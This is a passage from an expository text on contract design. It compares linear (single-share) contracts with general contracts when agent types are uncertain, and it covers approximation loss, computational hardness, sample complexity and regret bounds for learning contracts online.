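The best share is 3/8. If more than half of the salespeople were experienced, it would be 1/2.

Replacing the mix with one average agent can make the principal expect much more than she will earn. The average cost here is 4/3 of the cost in the running example, and an agent with that cost would take action 2 at a share of 1/3, so the principal would expect to earn 2.67. But the novices do nothing at that share, and she earns 0.89.

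### How much a single share can lose

The loss from using a linear contract can grow with the number of actions when there is one known agent, but with many types it can be large even if each agent only decides whether to work. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti show this in *Bayesian Agency* with an instance in which each type can produce only one particular reward. The example below is a version with three types and money rescaled.

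| Type | Reward if he works | Cost of working | Share at which he works | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 | 1/2 | 1/21 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 3/4 | 4/21 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7/8 | 16/21 |

The best contract pays 16 for a reward of 32, 12 for a reward of 16, and 7 for a reward of 8. Every type breaks even and works, and the principal earns 48/21, or about 2.29. Each type contributes the same amount to this profit, because less profitable types are more common. To get all three types to work with a single share, she has to offer 7/8. She then overpays types 1 and 2 and earns 28/21, or about 1.33, which is the most she can earn with any single share.

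If the pattern continues to ℓ types, the best contract earns more than ℓ/2 times as much as the best share. But the instance quickly becomes unrealistic. With 20 types, the ratio is just over 10, but the highest reward is about half a million times the lowest, and most of the agents produce almost nothing.

If, for each type separately, some linear contract does well, the ratio need not get worse than order ℓ. This is because some type accounts for at least 1/ℓ of the best contract's profit, and the principal can choose her share for that type alone.

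The principal may also be unable to find a better contract, because *Bayesian Agency* proves that it is NP-hard to find a contract of any form whose loss is of order ℓ^(1−ε), for any ε above zero. The proof turns a network into a contract problem with one type per node. To earn a good profit from a type, the principal has to pay for an outcome linked to that type's node, but this payment gives the types at neighbouring nodes an incentive to take a worse action. She can therefore earn well only from a set of types no two of which are neighbours, and finding a large set like this is a well-known hard problem.

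This is a worst-case result. If the number of types or the number of outcomes is fixed, the principal can find the best contract in polynomial time. With three types of agent, for example, computational difficulty is not a reason to settle for a linear contract.

### When differences between agents help

*Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion in a narrower model. Action i takes γ_i units of effort, and the agent's type is his cost c per unit. Each action has the same outcome probabilities for all types. The principal knows the distribution of c and can offer a menu of contracts for the agent to choose from.

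Suppose the running example's actions take 0, 1 and 2 units of effort, and c is spread evenly between 0 and 4. At a share α, the agent takes action 3 if c is at most 2α, and action 2 if c is between 2α and 4α. The average reward is (6 × 2α + 4 × 2α)/4 = 5α, so the principal earns 5α(1 − α). Her best share is 1/2, which earns her 1.25.

No contract or menu earns more than this. If the principal wants an agent with cost c to work harder, she generally has to leave more money to every agent with a lower cost. When costs are spread evenly from 0 upwards, this makes an agent with cost c as expensive to her as an agent with cost 2c whom she could pay exactly his cost. Her profit is therefore at most the average welfare with every cost doubled, which is 1.25 here. At a share of 1/2, the agent maximises R_i/2 − cγ_i, which is half of R_i − 2cγ_i, so he takes the action that maximises welfare with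 his cost doubled.

The bonus (0, 0, 3) beats every share in the running example only because it is tuned to one particular cost.

Alon and colleagues prove a general guarantee using the same observation about costs. At a share α, an agent with cost αc behaves like an agent with cost c who keeps the whole reward. Let q be the fraction of agents with costs of at most c_q. At a share α, each of these agents brings in at least as much as an agent with cost c_q/α would if he kept everything, and hence at least that agent's welfare. Agents with even higher costs have lower welfare. If agents with costs above c_q/α contribute a fraction η of the total welfare, the principal earns at least

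(1 − α)qη

times the total.

In the example above, this formula guarantees only about 3 percent of the welfare, although a share of 1/2 earns half of it. Sharper guarantees use the shape of the distribution. If costs start at 0 and higher costs are never more common than lower ones, some share earns at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare. If the lowest cost is above 0, some share still earns at least a ninth, provided that agents whose costs are more than three times the lowest contribute at least two thirds of the welfare.

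A wide range of costs doesn't by itself keep the loss small. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100, but only agents with costs very close to 1 can do anything worthwhile. The principal then in effect faces one known agent, and the loss can again grow with the number of actions. In this model it can't grow faster than that, however many types there are.

These results are compatible with those in *Bayesian Agency* because the types differ in another way. In the three-type instance, the principal can tell from the reward which type produced it, so a general contract can pay each type his own cost. When all types have the same outcome probabilities, the principal learns much less about the agent's cost from the reward. It therefore matters whether a company's weaker salespeople make the same sales with more effort or sell different things. If they sell different things, the company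 may earn much more by paying a separate rate for each product than by paying a single commission.

### Choosing a share from a sample

A principal who doesn't know how common each type is may have data on a sample of agents. Dütting and colleagues, in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that she sees the full costs and outcome probabilities of s agents, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. She can calculate the profit she would have made from the sample with any share, and she picks the share with the highest average profit. The question is how many agents she must sample for her share's expected profit to be within ε of the best share's with probability at least 1 − δ.

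For one share chosen in advance, a standard bound on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality) shows that

ln(2/δ)/(2a²)

agents are enough to estimate its profit to within a. For K shares at once, it is enough to replace δ with δ/K. Suppose she wants ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. She tries the 101 multiples of 0.01, which costs her at most 0.01 compared with searching every share, and she estimates each profit to within 0.045. Picking the best share on the sample then loses at most another 0.09. This takes ln(4,040)/0.00405, or about 2,050 agents.

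In general, this method needs on the order of (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² agents. The ln(1/ε) term appears because a finer grid has more shares, and the estimate for any one of them could be wrong.

Dütting and colleagues also bound the error for every share at once. They use the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible a class of contracts is. A very flexible class needs more data because it can fit almost any sample by accident. The pseudo-dimension is at least d if we can choose d agents, and a profit threshold for each, so that for every subset of these agents, some share earns at least the threshold from each agent in the subset and less than the threshold from each of the others.

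As the share α rises from 0 to 1, the profit from one agent jumps at most n − 1 times and falls between jumps, so it crosses his threshold at most 2n − 1 times. With d agents, there are therefore at most d(2n − 1) + 1 different patterns of profits above and below the thresholds. All 2^d patterns have to appear, which limits d to 14 when there are 1,000 actions. In general, the pseudo-dimension is of order ln n, so the number of agents needed for this stronger guarantee is of order (ln n + ln(1/δ))/ε².

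Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, removes both extra terms. He proves that a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε² agents is enough for every share at once, whatever the number of actions or outcomes. This matches a lower bound from the pseudo-dimension paper, so only the constant can still improve. The principal also needs less information, because she only has to be able to find the sample's average profit at any share she chooses.

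The proof uses a short list of shares to approximate all the others on the sample. Evenly spaced shares might not be enough, since many of the sampled agents could switch actions between two neighbouring shares. Høgsgaard therefore also divides the range of the sample's average reward into steps of size ν. The average reward never falls as the share rises, so the shares that belong to one step form an interval, and he adds one share from each interval to the list. Every share is then within ν of some share on the list, both in value and in average reward.

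A larger share never lowers any agent's expected reward, so the differences in reward between a share and its stand-in have the same sign for all agents and can't cancel out in the average. The average difference per agent is therefore at most ν in reward and 2ν in profit. The list has at most 6/ν shares, regardless of n and m.

Høgsgaard removes the ln(1/ε) by chaining, which combines lists of increasing precision. The more precise lists are longer, but their neighbouring shares earn almost the same on the sample, so comparing them adds little error.

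His stated requirement is

6,912 ln(4/δ)/ε²

agents. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is about three million, and his proof uses twice the constant, which would make it six million. He did not try to optimise it. The grid calculation above needs about 2,050 agents for the same guarantee on the chosen share, and it remains the smaller number at any accuracy a principal could want. His theorem settles how the requirement grows, but she should not use its constant to plan a study.

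For contracts that can pay any amount from 0 to 1 for each outcome, the number of sampled agents has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes. If payments have no upper limit, Dütting and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough.

Getting such a sample is the more serious practical difficulty. Høgsgaard's example is a music platform that tests several royalty rates on a few musicians before changing the rate for everyone. Such a pilot shows how the musicians respond to the rates tested, but the theorem assumes that the platform can work out their response to every rate. Even with a grid, the platform would need to know how each musician responds to every rate on the grid.

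### Learning by offering contracts

Often the principal can learn only by making offers. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2023) models this case over T rounds. In each round, a new agent arrives with a type drawn from an unknown distribution. The principal offers a share, the agent takes his best action, and she sees the outcome. She never learns the agent's type or action, or what another share would have earned. Her regret is the expected profit from offering the best single share in every round, minus the expected profit she makes. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1.

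Suppose the principal uses only K evenly spaced shares. Rounding the best share up to the next one on this grid costs her about 1/K per round, or T/K over T rounds. She also has to learn which of the K shares is best. Because outcomes are random, she needs about 1/Δ² trials to detect that a share earns Δ less than the best one. Each trial costs her Δ, so ruling out K such shares costs about K/Δ. Shares that fall short by less than Δ cost her at most ΔT in total, even if she never rules them out. K/Δ and ΔT are equal when Δ = √(K/T), and both are then √(KT).

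A finer grid lowers T/K but raises √(KT). The two terms are equal when K = T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the principal should use a grid of about 100 shares, and her total loss is on the order of 10,000, or 1 percent of the highest possible reward per round.

Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound of 2T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), which is about 48,000 for a million rounds. Their algorithm computes the average profit from each share so far and adds a margin of √(2 log T/N), where N is the number of times she has offered that share. It then offers the share with the highest total, which favors shares that have earned high average profits or that she has rarely offered.

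They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order T^(2/3) in general, even if every agent has the same type and there are only two outcomes. As in the lower bound on grid queries by Klimm and colleagues, the best shares can lie in one narrow window, where the profit is higher by ε. The window could be in about 1/ε places, and checking each one takes about 1/ε² trials, so checking them all takes about 1/ε³. If T is about that large, the principal spends much of her time outside the window and loses about εT, which is about T^(2/3).

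All these results assume that each agent thinks only about the current round. That is reasonable for workers who pass through a crowdsourcing platform, but a long-term employee might turn down small shares for a while to teach the principal to offer larger ones.

### What better feedback is worth

Dütting and colleagues consider a principal who learns the agent's full type after committing to a contract. She can then calculate what every share would have earned in that round, so she doesn't need exploratory rounds. Her regret from choosing among K shares is about √(T log K) instead of √(KT). With a grid of √T shares, her total regret is of order √(T log T).

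*Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions* (Duetting, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2023) shows that regret can be far lower still when the agent is fixed and the principal observes her exact expected profit after each offer, rather than a single noisy outcome. One trial per share is then enough, and her regret is of order log log T, which is the best possible.

An agent who either does nothing or produces a reward of 1 for certain shows how regret can be so small. Suppose the principal knows that the smallest share that will make him work lies in an interval of width Δ. An offer even slightly below that share loses her the whole profit from the round, while an offer above it costs her at most Δ. She therefore starts at the top of the interval and lowers her offer in steps of Δ² until he refuses to work. She makes at most about 1/Δ successful offers, which together cost her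 at most about 1, and the failed offer costs at most 1 more. She then repeats the search on the remaining interval, which has width Δ². The widths go from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, so about five repetitions are enough for a million rounds.

The table shows how regret grows in each model, leaving out constants and, where the outcome is all she sees, logarithms.

| What the principal sees after a round | Agents | Order of regret | For a million rounds |
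|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Fixed or drawn at random | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| The outcome | Fixed, with n = 10 actions | √(nT) | 3,200 |
| The agent's full type | A new type each round | √(T log T) | 3,700 |
| Her exact expected profit at the share she offered | Fixed | log log T | 3 |

The result in the second row comes from *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025). The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues uses an agent whose number of actions grows like T^(1/3). An agent with fewer actions has fewer critical values. If the principal knew these values, she would have only n shares to compare, and her regret would be of order √(nT).

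The principal doesn't know where the jumps in the reward are, and looking for all of them would be a mistake, because a small jump takes many trials to detect and may not be worth finding. Bacchiocchi and colleagues first look only for large jumps, discard the shares that clearly earn too little, then halve the size of jump they look for and repeat. By the time they look for small jumps, the remaining shares all earn nearly as much as the best one, so trying them loses little reward.

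This achieves regret of order √(nT), up to logarithms, without any knowledge of the agent. With ℓ types drawn at random, the order is √(nℓT), because the types' critical values divide the range of shares into at most nℓ intervals. This bound improves on T^(2/3) when nℓ is below T^(1/3). Over a million rounds, nℓ must be below 100, which holds, for example, with ten types and nine actions each.

### Why general contracts are harder to learn

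If the principal may choose a separate payment between 0 and 1 for each of m outcomes, Zhu and colleagues show that her regret can be at least of order

T^(1 − 1/(m+2)).

With ten outcomes and a million rounds, this is about 316,000, an average of nearly a third of the highest possible reward per round. To cut the average loss to 0.1, she would need on the order of 10^12 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a linear contract. The best known upper bound without further assumptions is √m × T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) points out that this exceeds T, and so guarantees nothing, unless T is exponential in the number of outcomes.

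The lower bound holds even when all agents are identical, so it does not depend on the variety of types. In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the principal can always err safely in a linear contract by offering slightly more than the best share, since she loses only slightly more in pay. With separate payments, raising one of them can make the agent switch to a worse action. To protect her profit, she must move all the payments towards the rewards in nearly the right proportions, and covering all the possibilities this way takes a huge number of trial contracts.

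The two kinds of regret have different benchmarks, however. A principal who learns the best share exactly still loses, in every round, any extra profit the best contract would earn over the best linear one. Learning a share quickly is most valuable when there are few rounds or the best share is nearly as good as the best contract.

General contracts also become much easier to learn if the principal knows more at the start. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) considers agents who differ only in their cost per unit of effort and achieves regret of order T^(3/4), multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. This bound requires the costs to be drawn at random from a distribution that isn't too concentrated anywhere.

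In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) drop that condition for agents who either work or shirk. The principal knows how much effort each action takes and the probability of every outcome under both actions, but she doesn't know the agent's cost per unit of effort and observes only outcomes. Even if that cost varies arbitrarily from round to round, her regret against the best fixed contract is of order T^(2/3), regardless of the number of outcomes.

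They get this by searching over one number, the gap, which is how much more an agent expects to be paid for working than for shirking. His decision depends only on this gap, and a linear program finds the cheapest contract for each gap. Evenly spaced gaps could fail, because a slightly larger gap may cost the principal much more. Poiani and colleagues instead space the gaps so that the expected pay for working rises by ε from one to the next. This leaves about 1/ε contracts to compare, and the balance between grid error and exploration is the same as for shares.

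If the agent's cost is the same in every round, regret falls to order √T, up to logarithms. The principal estimates the cost by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, then moves the payments slightly towards the rewards in case her estimate is a little off. Let D measure how much the outcome probabilities of working and shirking differ. She needs about 1/D² rounds to tell which action the agent took, but she loses only about D per round from a wrong contract, so she loses about 1/D per test. If D is below 1/√T, she pays nothing and loses at most about √T in total. Otherwise, she loses at most about √T per test.

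If the agent can only work or shirk and the principal knows the outcome probabilities, she can therefore learn a general contract about as fast as a share. If she doesn't know them, she can still learn a share, because the algorithms of Zhu and colleagues and of Bacchiocchi and colleagues don't use them.
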